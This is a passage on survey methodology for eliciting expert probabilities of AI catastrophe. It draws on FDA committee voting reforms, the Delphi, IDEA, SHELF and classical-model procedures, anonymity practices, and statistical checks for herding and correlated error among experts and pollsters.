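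Frey and van de Rijt contrast their results with earlier experiments in which everyone first voted alone and could then revise after seeing the other votes. In those experiments, majorities became more accurate after the revisions. The contrast is between separate studies, so it is less secure than a direct comparison, but it fits the theory well, because an early mistake cannot keep later evidence out of the record once everyone has recorded an independent answer.

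### The FDA changes how its experts vote

In 2007 the FDA changed how its advisory committees vote on whether to recommend new drugs and medical devices. The agency usually asks a committee for advice when the evidence is difficult or the product is controversial. Members hear presentations from the manufacturer and the agency, discuss them for most of a day and then vote on set questions, such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve.

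Until the middle of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in turn, and each could explain their vote before the next person spoke. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a member whom the chairman asked to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted at the same time, at first sometimes by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They state their votes and reasons publicly only after the vote has closed. Votes carried names both before and after the change, so the reform tests the effect of seeing earlier votes separately from the effect of anonymity.

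The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives the risk of "momentum" as a reason for the reform, meaning that members might follow earlier votes, perhaps without realising it. In *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2010) note that the agency also worried that a member who explains a vote may change how the others understand the question, so that the last voter answers a different question from the first. The same could happen in a survey if the organiser publishes respondents' comments while it is still open.

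#### Fewer unanimous votes

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 1,091 committee votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous when members voted in turn, compared with 26% when they voted at the same time. After adjustment for differences between committees, products and questions, the gap is smaller, at 44.5% compared with 32.1%. In a partly overlapping set of 813 votes, Newham and Midjord found that the share of unanimous votes fell from 48% when members voted in turn to 29% when they voted at the same time.

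Unanimity is a sensitive measure because a single dissenter ends it. In Newham and Midjord's data, the average majority shrank only from 87% of the committee to 84%. Still, a unanimous vote has special authority. According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. If some of the earlier unanimity came from members following one another, it made the committees' advice look firmer than it was.

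Members might also agree because the evidence is clear, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate herding from honest agreement. In their model, each member forms a private assessment, which is wrong about 20% of the time. Some members vote on that assessment alone, and others also consider the votes they have heard. The votes cast at the same time show how members behave without herding, and the order of the votes cast in turn shows how far earlier votes swayed later ones.

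They estimate that around half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, which the member would have cast differently without hearing the others. Herd votes were much rarer than the willingness to follow because the earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own assessment or were too evenly split to outweigh it. Of the temporary members, 55% were willing to follow, compared with 38% of the regular ones. An AI survey that recruits specialists from other fields should therefore take particular care to hide the panel's answers from them, since they may also feel like guests on the panel.

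When Newham and Midjord simulated committees voting on an evenly balanced question, herding in nine of every hundred votes raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%. It also made the committees less likely to reach the correct assessment, especially when members' private information was poor. Information about AI catastrophe is poorer than clinical trial data, so letting experts see each other's answers could do more harm on that subject, although the model concerns yes/no votes and not probabilities.

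#### Better discussions

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers another explanation for the fall in unanimity. Members know the voting rule before the meeting starts and can adjust how they prepare and discuss. Those who vote at the same time have to draw out their colleagues' knowledge beforehand, whereas those who vote in turn can expect to hear at least some of their colleagues' votes before casting their own.

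The meeting transcripts fit this account. After the reform, the share of questions that named another voting member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal. Discussions also covered a wider range of subjects, judging by how far apart in meaning the words in each transcript were. The paper attributes just over half of the fall in unanimity to these broader discussions.

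That share is uncertain. Broader discussion leaves almost as much of the fall unexplained as it explains, and the estimate is so imprecise that it could be zero or twice as large. A complicated drug could also cause both a wide-ranging discussion and a divided vote. Even so, the transcripts cast doubt on the estimate that 9% of votes were herd votes. Newham and Midjord used votes from after the reform to judge how good members' information was without herding. If the reform improved that information, their comparison is somewhat biased.

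The committees' recommendations may also have improved. When members voted in turn, 6 of the 70 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 when members voted at the same time. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, 33% of those from before the reform later received one, compared with 9% of those from after it. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the reform and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

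However, drugs approved later have had less time for their dangers to emerge. Once the paper adjusts for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings remains statistically clear. For drugs that already had a warning, upgrades may even have become more frequent after the reform, but the estimate is very imprecise. All the committees switched at once, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period. The evidence that votes became less uniform is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they became more accurate.

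#### Speaking order still matters

Even when votes are hidden, members still hear what others say before voting. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a 2013 paper by David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee, examines meetings of one FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. The data include only votes with at least one dissenter. Members who spoke later were more often in the minority, whether they voted in turn or at the same time. This panel sometimes voted at the same time even before the general reform.

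A cascade would produce the opposite pattern, with late voters joining the majority. The observed pattern may arise because early speakers decide what the discussion is about and win over the undecided, while the last speakers have little time left to persuade anyone. Seating determined the speaking order, so the pattern could also arise if staff tended to put certain kinds of members at the end of the table. In the drug committees, Newham and Midjord found no link between members' voting order and characteristics such as education, but those were different committees. An organiser can collect experts' answers before anyone speaks and draw the speaking order by lot.

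### Keeping answers hidden while a survey is open

Committee members vote within seconds of each other, but a survey may stay open for weeks. People can also join a question on a forecasting website at any time, so some sites hide the crowd's forecast at first. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, hides it for a period after a question opens, which stops the first few forecasts from anchoring everyone else's. Anyone who arrives after that period sees the crowd's forecast before answering.

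For a survey, Estimize's rule of hiding other forecasts until a user has submitted one is better than revealing them on a fixed date, because it protects every expert's first answer, not just the early ones. But an expert who has answered can see the results and pass them on to one who hasn't. An organiser who doesn't need to show results immediately should hide them from everyone until the survey closes.

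Respondents can also reveal their answers to each other before the survey closes. They work together, and some may post their answers while others are still thinking. A shorter survey period leaves less time for this and makes it less likely that a dramatic week like that of September 2026 falls within it. But it also excludes busy experts, who may differ from the rest, so two weeks with one reminder is probably a better compromise than two days.

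The FDA's experience shows how easily small leaks arise. Members who voted by raising their hands could look around the table before voting. At meetings with several questions, members learned the result of one vote before casting the next. The drop in unanimity remained when the transcript study excluded hand-raising, and also when it kept only the first vote of each meeting, so these leaks do not explain it. A survey can avoid the second leak by showing no results between questions.

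### Who knows which answer is whose

A survey described as anonymous may hide experts' names from the other experts, from the public or from the organiser. These kinds of anonymity protect against different pressures and have different drawbacks.

Anonymity among panel members matters once they see each other's answers. The Delphi method leaves names out so that experts judge a famous colleague's 50% on the same terms as anyone else's number. In a sealed round, experts don't see each other's answers, but they may still answer more cautiously if they know that their colleagues will later see their names next to their numbers.

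Withholding experts' names from the public protects them from employers, funders and journalists. Someone at an AI company may not want to publicly give the danger a probability of 40%, and someone whose research grants depend on the danger being serious may not want to give it 0.1%. The strongest objection is that readers can no longer hold anyone responsible for an answer. FDA guidance says that secret ballots are generally unsuitable for its committees because each member's opinion should be clearly understood and identified with that member.

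Urfalino and Costa connect this view to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that voting in public usually keeps people to their duty, except where publicity leaves voters at the mercy of particular interests. A public vote can have both effects at once. In 2005, an FDA committee narrowly supported letting two controversial painkillers stay on or return to the market, and a study for *The New York Times* then found that 10 of its 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Public votes let outsiders check whether such members voted differently from the others, but they also let a company see whether its consultants voted as it hoped.

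US central bankers provide evidence on how publicity changes what experts say. In 1993, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2014), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, compares the committee's discussions before and after the change. The researchers expected publicity to affect less experienced members most, because they still had reputations to build. They found evidence that publicity led members to contribute more information but also made them more conformist. On balance, the discussions seemed to become more informative.

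The evidence from central bankers is not enough to conclude that AI experts should sign their answers. The central bankers were preparing arguments for a meeting, where extra work shows in what they say, but a survey answer may be a single number, which doesn't show how much thought went into it. Interest-rate decisions also have consequences within a few years, so a committee member who argued badly may be embarrassed when the transcript appears. Nobody will be able to check most probabilities of catastrophe that soon, so asking experts to sign them would mainly discourage unusual answers.

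The case for publishing experts' names is stronger for questions that will soon have an answer, such as next year's benchmark scores, because a public record rewards accuracy and helps readers decide whom to trust. Even then, the organiser can score experts without publishing their names.

Scoring requires the organiser to know which answers came from the same person. If experts were fully anonymous even to the organiser, the organiser could not build track records, compare an expert's answers before and after a discussion, or ask the one person who answered 60% what she knows. It would also be harder to stop someone from answering twice. However, nobody could leak or demand the names, which might matter to an employee whose contract forbids discussing unreleased systems. For most panels, it is enough to give each expert a code number and store the list linking codes to names separately from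 the answers.

Letting experts choose whether to publish their names weakens the protection for those who stay anonymous. Urfalino and Costa cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that voters are fully free only if they are required to keep their choice secret. If secrecy is optional, someone with power over them can ask them to reveal their choice. Likewise, if half of a company's researchers publish their survey answers, their managers may wonder about the other half. Experts can still state their views elsewhere, but the organiser need not supply proof of what they answered.

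Removing names is also not enough to keep answers anonymous in a small field. Attributing an answer to "a former OpenAI researcher now working for a government" practically identifies the person. The organiser can publish results for broad groups, such as company employees and academics, and merge any group of fewer than about ten people with another. Readers can still check whether people with a financial interest in AI answer differently, which is the main reason they would want names.

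### A protocol for sealed answers

1. Fix the questions, the closing date and the plan for publication before inviting anyone. Tell experts that nobody on the panel will see any answers until the survey closes, so that they know they cannot rely on the others.
2. Give each expert a personal code and keep the list of names apart from the answers. Explain exactly who can see the list.
3. Invite everyone on the same day and record the time of every answer. Ask experts not to discuss or publish their answers before the closing date.
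4. Show no running totals, earlier survey results or comments from other respondents. If one expert asks what a question means, send the reply to the whole panel.
5. Let experts correct their own answers until the survey closes, and keep every version.
6. Ask at the end whether the expert has heard how any other panel member answered, and if so, what they heard.
7. Save a copy of the complete set at closing time that nobody can alter. Only then calculate the average judgement or show any answers to the panel.

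If the experts meet in person, they can write down their answers instead. They should answer all the questions before the discussion begins, because discussing the first question may reveal how people will answer the others.

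## Letting experts compare answers after a sealed first round

Once the organiser has saved the sealed answers, the experts can compare them without erasing the record of what each thought alone. Some mistakes come to light only when experts compare answers. One expert may have read "catastrophe" as any disaster that kills a million people, when the question was about extinction. Another may have typed 0.5, meaning a half, into a box that expected a percentage. An expert may also know something that would change everybody else's answer.

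In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef in the Great Barrier Reef. All but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so large that the mean was 10.16. After a discussion, three experts revised their answers, including the one who had given the very large figure, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

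An organiser who took the median of the sealed answers would have got 0.5 or less before any discussion, so the example exaggerates what discussion adds. But a median would also ignore an extreme answer based on private evidence, and the other experts are often the best people to distinguish such an answer from a mistake.

### Four procedures

#### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an account of it in 1963. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version:

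1. The experts say in their own words which issues matter, and the organiser turns their replies into a questionnaire. Many organisers skip this step and write the questions themselves.
2. Each expert answers the questionnaire privately.
3. The organiser shows everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, without any names.
4. The experts answer again. The organiser may ask those outside the middle half to explain why, and passes on their reasons anonymously.
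5. The rounds continue until the answers settle, and the average judgement comes from the last round.

Rowe and Wright recommend five to twenty experts and about three rounds. The evidence for three rounds is thin. In one study accuracy rose until the fourth round, and in another it rose until the third and then fell. Some experts also drop out after every round. Experts may settle on different answers, and Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when they have good reasons to disagree.

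#### IDEA

In Delphi the experts never speak to each other, which makes misunderstandings hard to clear up. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which grew out of Australian work on biosecurity, adds a discussion. The experts make one estimate before the discussion and another after it.

In the first round, experts may consult any source and any person except each other. For a probability, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the best guess last keeps it from anchoring the other two. For a quantity, they also say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until this round is over, so that experts start from their own sources.

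The organiser then shows the panel a graph of every answer, labelled with code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure high or low. Afterwards the experts answer again in private, and the organiser combines the second answers, usually by taking their mean. People often reveal which first answer was theirs during a face-to-face discussion, so the organiser keeps the second answers strictly anonymous.

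#### SHELF

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which also starts with private judgements. After reading a shared summary of the evidence, each expert writes down a plausible range, a median and usually quartiles for the unknown quantity. The facilitator turns these into probability distributions, shows them side by side and leads a discussion. The facilitator then asks the group to agree on a single distribution for what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This makes agreement possible because nobody has to adopt the result as a personal opinion.

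Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, object to seeking consensus in this way. Other people cannot easily check or repeat how a group reached agreement, and groups that talk their way to a single view tend to be overconfident. On a question that will never have a known answer, the agreed distribution also hides how much the experts still disagree. An organiser who uses SHELF should therefore publish the private distributions as well.

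#### The classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model doesn't require experts to agree or to answer a second round. The experts answer the questions of interest, along with calibration questions from their own field whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. They usually give three values for each quantity: a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. The truth should then fall between the low and high values nine times in ten.

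An expert whose ranges contain the truth on only four of ten calibration questions gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 sets of ten. Cooke's actual score also depends on how often the truth falls on each side of the expert's median, and it rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving enormous ones. The organiser then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions of interest.

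Hanea and colleagues report a comparison by Colson and Cooke in which weights of this kind did better than equal weights in 54 of 73 expert studies. Most of the questions of interest had no known answer, so the comparison used calibration questions both to set the weights and to test them. This problem would be worse in a survey on AI catastrophe, because its calibration questions could only cover things like benchmark scores or computing costs.

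| Procedure | What is hidden | What the experts see | What the organiser combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Names throughout, and answers until each round closes | Median and quartiles, often with reasons | Answers from the last round |
| IDEA | Other experts' answers in round one, and who gave which answer in round two | Every first answer under a code name, then a discussion | Answers from the second round |
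| SHELF | Other experts' judgements until all have written their own | Every expert's distribution, then a discussion | Nothing, because the group agrees on one distribution |
| Classical model | Other experts' answers throughout | Training and briefing only | Answers from the only round, weighted by score |

### How revised answers have performed

Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with a plain average of answers from people who had not interacted, often the same panel's first-round answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

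The score of twelve to two overstates the evidence for Delphi. Only five of the twelve studies found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. The other seven gave qualified support, such as finding that Delphi did better more often than not. Rowe and Wright say the gains are not always large and may not justify the expense.

Part of the gain may also come from people reconsidering their own answers. In two studies that included people who answered again without feedback, feedback either added nothing or made the answers worse. But answering twice doesn't reliably help by itself. The students who worked alone in the experiment by Gürçay and colleagues did not improve.

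Whether comparing answers improves accuracy seems to depend on how well the panel knows the subject. In one study, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds when the questions came from their own field, and less accurate when the questions came from outside it. When nobody on the panel knows much, people move towards a median of guesses. This is a reason not to run a second round on extinction risk among machine-learning researchers who have never studied it.

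IDEA's largest test came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten used the protocol to forecast geopolitical events. Together they answered 155 questions, though nobody answered more than 96. Hanea and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.18. Among participants whose average score changed after discussion, most improved.

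The study had no group that answered twice without discussing, so participants reconsidering their answers alone could explain some of this improvement too. Participants who posted more comments and sources were more accurate, but they may simply have been more diligent. Participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion, although narrow ranges were not a reliable sign of accuracy.

Hanea and colleagues report that the dependence between participants' answers, after allowing for what actually happened, was effectively the same before and after discussion. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* instead reports a "relatively modest" loss of independence, which greater accuracy made up for. In Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016), *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, the IDEA protocol also did well against an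 equally weighted average and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a second test, with questions closer to scientific work. Seventy-six people, randomly divided into eight groups, answered questions about 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than individuals' answers, and the second round improved both.

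The Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament, found that forecasters working in online teams outperformed those working alone. Team members knew each other only by their online names. They shared information, explained their reasoning, criticised each other's reasoning and could reveal their predictions. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the key to the project's accuracy was selecting the best performers, training them and then putting them in teams. Selection and training therefore contributed to the success of its best teams, as well as discussion.

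### Why comparing answers helped these panels

Seeing other forecasts made the average worse on Estimize, where many users looked before committing to a number and saw mainly other people's numbers. Delphi and IDEA record a first answer before showing participants anything. Frey and van de Rijt's comparison of voting in turn with revising a private vote also suggests that committing to an answer first helps. But a recorded first answer is not enough by itself, since the Zurich students had one and their averages hardly improved.

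The Good Judgment Project had no formal first round, but its forecasters exchanged reasons and had their forecasts scored against events. Scores give someone who follows a confident teammate into several bad forecasts a chance to notice. Estimize users also got scores, so scoring alone cannot be enough. The evenly connected groups of Becker and colleagues improved even though they exchanged only numbers, not reasons. A recorded answer, an exchange of reasons and regular scores each seem likely to help, but no experiment has varied all three separately, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

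Experts on AI catastrophe can have the first two but not the third. As a partial substitute, the organiser can include a few questions that will be resolved within a year and ask them in both rounds. If discussion made those answers less accurate, the organiser has reason to distrust its effect on the other answers. If it made them more accurate, that is weaker evidence that it improved the others, because experts who argue soundly about next year's benchmarks may still argue badly about extinction.

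### Showing numbers or showing reasons

Rowe and Wright tested the two kinds of feedback in a 1996 experiment. Between rounds, some panellists saw nothing, some saw means and medians, and some saw other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, unlike the larger changes in the other two groups.

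An expert who sees only the group's median can learn that others disagree, but not whether they know something the expert doesn't, and so has to choose between ignoring them and deferring to them. If experts also see each other's reasons, they can check them. For example, if a colleague's low estimate depends on a safety technique that failed in a recent test, an expert who knows about the failure can discount the estimate and tell the others why.

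In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) model mathematically what experts' reasons add to their probabilities. They treat each expert's evidence as a collection of pieces, some of which other experts also hold. A probability combines all of an expert's pieces into one number, whereas an explanation lets the reader see them separately and count each one only once.

Suppose ten equally well-informed experts have all read the same report, which supplies 30% of each one's evidence, and the other 70% is private. If they exchange only numbers, no one can do better than give all ten the same reduced weight. By the formula for the effective number of experts, with ρ = 0.3, their numbers are then worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 experts with separate evidence. If they also explain their reasoning, a reader can count the report once and add the ten private parts, which brings the total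 to 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 such experts.

That is the case most favourable to reasons. The overlaps may instead be spread so that each new expert repeats more and more of what earlier ones have said. With the same ρ, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula then gives a total of only 3.2 under their least favourable assumption. Reasons add nothing if ρ is 0, because there is no repetition to remove, or if ρ is 1, because nobody has anything new to say. AI experts share much of their reading but also have their own results and ideas, so they are probably somewhere in between.

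These theorems apply to perfectly rational people who explain their evidence truthfully and completely. Real experts leave things out, and a fluent writer can make a weak argument persuasive, so studies comparing Delphi with a procedure in which panellists talk between two private rounds have had mixed results. Of the six that Rowe and Wright cite, two favoured talking, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. Written reasons give eloquent speakers less of an advantage, while conversation is better for revealing when two people have understood a question differently.

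Writing out reasons takes effort and, in the model, benefits only the other experts. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore propose ignoring any answer without an explanation, and paying experts according to how much their reports improve a forecast. The payments can be calculated only if the outcome is known, but any organiser can ask for two or three sentences of explanation with each sealed answer. Experts should write their explanations before seeing anyone else's, because later they may adopt a colleague's argument to explain a number they already had.

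The organiser can then group the reasons by argument and source. The panel might learn, for example, that eight of its ten members relied on the same chart, which it could not learn from the median answer.

Rowe and Wright recommend showing averages and reasons together, although participants in the most successful condition of their experiment saw no averages. With a small and patient panel, the organiser can show the reasons first, collect a revised answer, then show the averages and collect another. Any change after the last step is due more to the averages than to the arguments. With a larger panel, the extra round will probably make too many participants drop out.

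### Telling learning from conformity

When answers move closer together after a comparison, the experts may have learned from each other or merely conformed. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, propose judging any such procedure by whether people change their opinions for the better. In their forecasting experiment, the number of other opinions people saw affected how likely they were to change their minds but not how much they improved. On questions without known answers, organisers have to rely on indirect signs of improvement.

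Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that pressure towards consensus remains even when answers are anonymous, and that panellists' confidence may reflect status more than expertise. Showing the panel how sure each member feels could therefore give the wrong people more influence.

Suppose five experts give sealed answers of 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%, with a mean of 13.4%, and the expert who answered 40% has seen worrying test results that the others haven't. If she describes the results and the others find them convincing, the second answers might be 12%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 40%, with a mean of 21.4%. If she instead sees only that her answer is far from the others and lowers it to 15%, while they keep theirs, the mean falls to 8.4%. The answers move closer together in both cases, but the panel uses her evidence only in the first.

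#### Who moved

According to one theory, Delphi works because better-informed panellists tend to keep their answers while the rest move towards the average. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, as in the evenly connected groups of Becker and colleagues, people who were more accurate at first changed their answers less. A rival theory is that the least confident panellists move, which helps only if more confident panellists know more. One study found that confident panellists changed their answers less, but Rowe and Wright found no sign of this in their experiment.

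The organiser of an AI survey has no accuracy scores by which to divide the panel, but can compare specialists who have worked on the question with panellists who have not. If the specialists changed their answers and the others did not, there is reason to doubt the revision.

#### Where they moved

Experts who copy each other's answers stay within the range of those answers. If five experts start between 2% and 10% and all rise to about 20% after one of them reports a test result, copying cannot explain the change. Movement towards the median is harder to interpret, because either copying or a good argument for the median could cause it.

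Separate groups make it easier to judge why experts agree after comparing answers. An organiser with a hundred experts can divide them at random into ten groups of ten that do not communicate with each other. The groups' average first answers should be similar. If each group then reaches close agreement but the groups settle on very different figures, the difference arose within the groups, either from a persuasive member or from evidence that only one group had. The organiser can check for such evidence by reading the experts' reasons.

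Dividing the panel into separate groups also reduces the error that discussion introduces. If a discussion typically shifts a group's average by 5 points in an unpredictable direction, a single discussion among all hundred experts typically introduces an error of 5 points. With ten separate groups, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error from discussion falls to 5/√10, or about 1.6 points.

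#### What changed their minds

Each expert who revises an answer should name the fact or argument that changed it, and the form should list "I had misread the question", "I had more time to think" and "others disagreed with me" as acceptable reasons. People do not always know why they changed their minds, so their stated reasons need to be checked against the record. If several experts credit the same argument, their answers should have moved in the direction it supports. An expert who cites an argument for higher risk but lowers their estimate was probably responding to something else.

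The organiser can get stronger evidence by randomly assigning some groups to see only each other's reasons and others to see only each other's numbers. If both sets of groups converge equally, the arguments may have contributed little. A third set that answers twice and sees nothing in between would show how much people change their answers unprompted.

### Publishing both rounds

Before the survey opens, the organiser should announce which round will supply the headline figure. Otherwise, the organiser may be tempted to wait for both results and choose the one that looks more reasonable, or more alarming. Evidence from Delphi and IDEA suggests that experts' estimates are usually better after they exchange reasons and revise their answers.

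The published results should give the mean, median and spread for each round, the number of people who changed their answers, and the reasons they gave. If the panel is large enough to protect its members' identities, the results should also show each person's first and second answers side by side.

Comparisons between rounds should include only people who took part in both. Suppose the sealed answers are 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%, and the expert who answered 40% drops out. The mean falls from 14% to 7.5% and the answers look far more alike, though nobody has changed their mind. Hemming and colleagues leave people who drop out of the final average, which is reasonable, but those people's sealed answers still belong in the published record of the first round, since an expert who left because the discussion seemed pointless may have been the one who disagreed most.

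## Checking for dependence and correcting for it

Sealing the answers stops panel members from copying each other during the survey, but their errors may still be correlated. The organiser can look for signs of correlation in the answers, and can get better evidence by showing experts a number at random or by scoring questions whose answers are known. None of these checks measures ρ for a question about extinction, but they can show whether a low value is believable.

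### Answers that agree too closely

Chance alone should make election polls differ, so unusually close agreement among them is suspicious. Suppose 20 pollsters each interview 800 randomly chosen voters in a state where two candidates are tied. The margins in their polls should have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Chance would produce a standard deviation as low as 1.5 points in fewer than one in a thousand such sets of polls. If the published margins vary that little, some pollsters may have herded, by adjusting an odd result towards the other polls or by not publishing it.

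Some observers suspected herding before the 2024 US presidential election. Hanania (2024), in *Are the Polls Too Close to Be Trusted*, measured the gap between the national polls most favourable to each candidate, which was 18 points in 2016, 12 in 2020 and 10 in 2024. This measure is crude because a single unusual poll can change it a lot. Without one poll that put Kamala Harris seven points ahead, the 2024 gap would have been six points.

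Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, examined 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign. They agree that the polls were remarkably consistent, especially in the swing states, but they tested for herding and found no evidence of it. They think a more likely cause is that more pollsters were using political information, such as how people had voted in 2020, to choose and weight their samples.

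Weighting can make polls agree without any copying. If a sample includes too many people who voted Democratic last time, the pollster counts each of them for a little less. Suppose 95% of voters choose the same party as before. Weighting every sample to match the previous result then removes most of the chance variation, and the standard deviation of the margin falls from 3.5 points to about 1.5. The 20 suspicious polls would then be as close together as we should expect without copying.

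The test is weaker for experts, because nobody knows how much honest experts should differ. They may agree because the evidence is strong or because they share a large error, since a shared error doesn't affect the spread of their answers. The 2024 polls agreed closely and were fairly accurate, but they overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points on average.

A wide spread of answers does not prove independence either. Suppose 50 experts answer 2% because they rely on one report, and 50 answer 40% because they rely on another. The standard deviation is 19 points, which looks like real disagreement, and the usual formula gives the mean a standard error of 1.9 points. But the panel contains only two independent opinions, which give a standard error of 19 points. A plot of all the answers would reveal the two groups. If the groups' answers overlapped, the organiser could find them only by sorting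 the answers by what the experts had read and where they had worked.

### Answers that follow published figures

Physicists have sometimes stayed close to published values that were wrong. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, much better ones, and found that physicists had often understated their margins of error. In 1941, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so the error was four times the stated uncertainty.

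Physicists can follow a published value without meaning to, because they tend to look for faults in their apparatus when a result is far from the accepted value but not when it is close. Suppose the true value of a constant is 100, the published value is 90, and each new laboratory publishes the midpoint between its own accurate measurement and the last published figure. The next three published values will be 95, 97.5 and 98.75, approaching the truth slowly from one side. Laboratories that ignored each other would have published values scattered around 100 from the start. But a slow drift doesn't prove that laboratories followed each other, because they may have started with the same flawed equipment and gradually improved it.

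In a survey, the organiser can look for a faster version of this pattern after a well-known person publishes a probability. If the figure is 10% and experts are following it, answers above 10% should fall and answers below it should rise. If the experts are all reacting to alarming news instead, most answers should rise, including those already above 10%.

This comparison requires answers from the same experts before and after the statement, since people who reply late to a survey may differ from those who reply early. Even among the same experts, extreme answers tend to move towards the middle the second time, because some of the first answers reflected slips or passing moods. Movement towards 10% from both sides is therefore good evidence of influence only if it exceeds the movement among experts who answered twice with no statement in between. Even then, it doesn't show whether the influenced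 experts deferred to the person who made the statement or learned something from it.

### Showing some experts a number at random

An experiment avoids most of these problems. Da and Huang could measure the effect of visible forecasts on Estimize because they decided at random who saw them. The organiser of an AI survey can do something similar after collecting the sealed answers. The organiser shows a random half of the panel the 10–20% that Geoffrey Hinton usually gives in public, and shows the other half his own view of more than 50%. Both figures are genuine, so the organiser deceives nobody. Everyone then answers again, and the organiser shows the whole panel both figures afterwards.

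If we treat the two figures as 15% and 50%, they are 35 points apart. If the two groups' second answers differ by 7 points on average, experts are giving the figure a weight of about one fifth. With 100 experts in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 25 in each group, the standard error is 5.7 points, and a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance. The test is usually more sensitive if we compare how much each expert's answer changed, instead of the second answers alone.

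The organiser can also use a publication whose date is known in advance, such as a major report on AI safety. A random half of the panel answers in the week before it appears and the other half in the week after. Any difference beyond chance comes from the report or from other events during that period, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the report's evidence from the effect of its authority.

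Both experiments measure how experts respond to new information. An expert who adopted a published figure years ago might ignore Hinton's number and still share most of their error with colleagues who adopted the same figure.

### Errors on questions with known answers

Scored questions come closest to measuring ρ. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compares polls with results in 27 American races for governor and senator. The polls understated the Democratic margin in 26 of them, and by about 4 points on average across all 27. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of a result this one-sided would have been less than one in a million.

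Morris (2026), who publishes polls himself, thinks most pollsters reached a politically representative set of people but guessed wrongly which of them would vote. The models that relied most on people's voting history seem to have been the least accurate. If he is right, the pollsters made the same error because they used similar methods, which could happen without any copying.

A shared error on past questions doesn't show which way to correct the next answer. Polls overstated Democratic margins in 2024 and understated them in 2026. An analyst who adjusted the 2026 polls for the 2024 error would have increased the average miss from about 4 points to nearly 7.

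The size of the correlation is more useful than the direction of the last error, and the organiser can estimate it from the experts' individual errors and the error of their average answer. Suppose 20 experts have a mean squared individual error of 400 on scored questions, and their average answer has a mean squared error of 100. The panel is then as accurate as four experts with independent errors, and the formula for the effective number gives ρ = 0.21. With only ten questions, this estimate is rough. Chance could easily move it to 0.09 or 0.33, which correspond to about seven independent experts and fewer than three.

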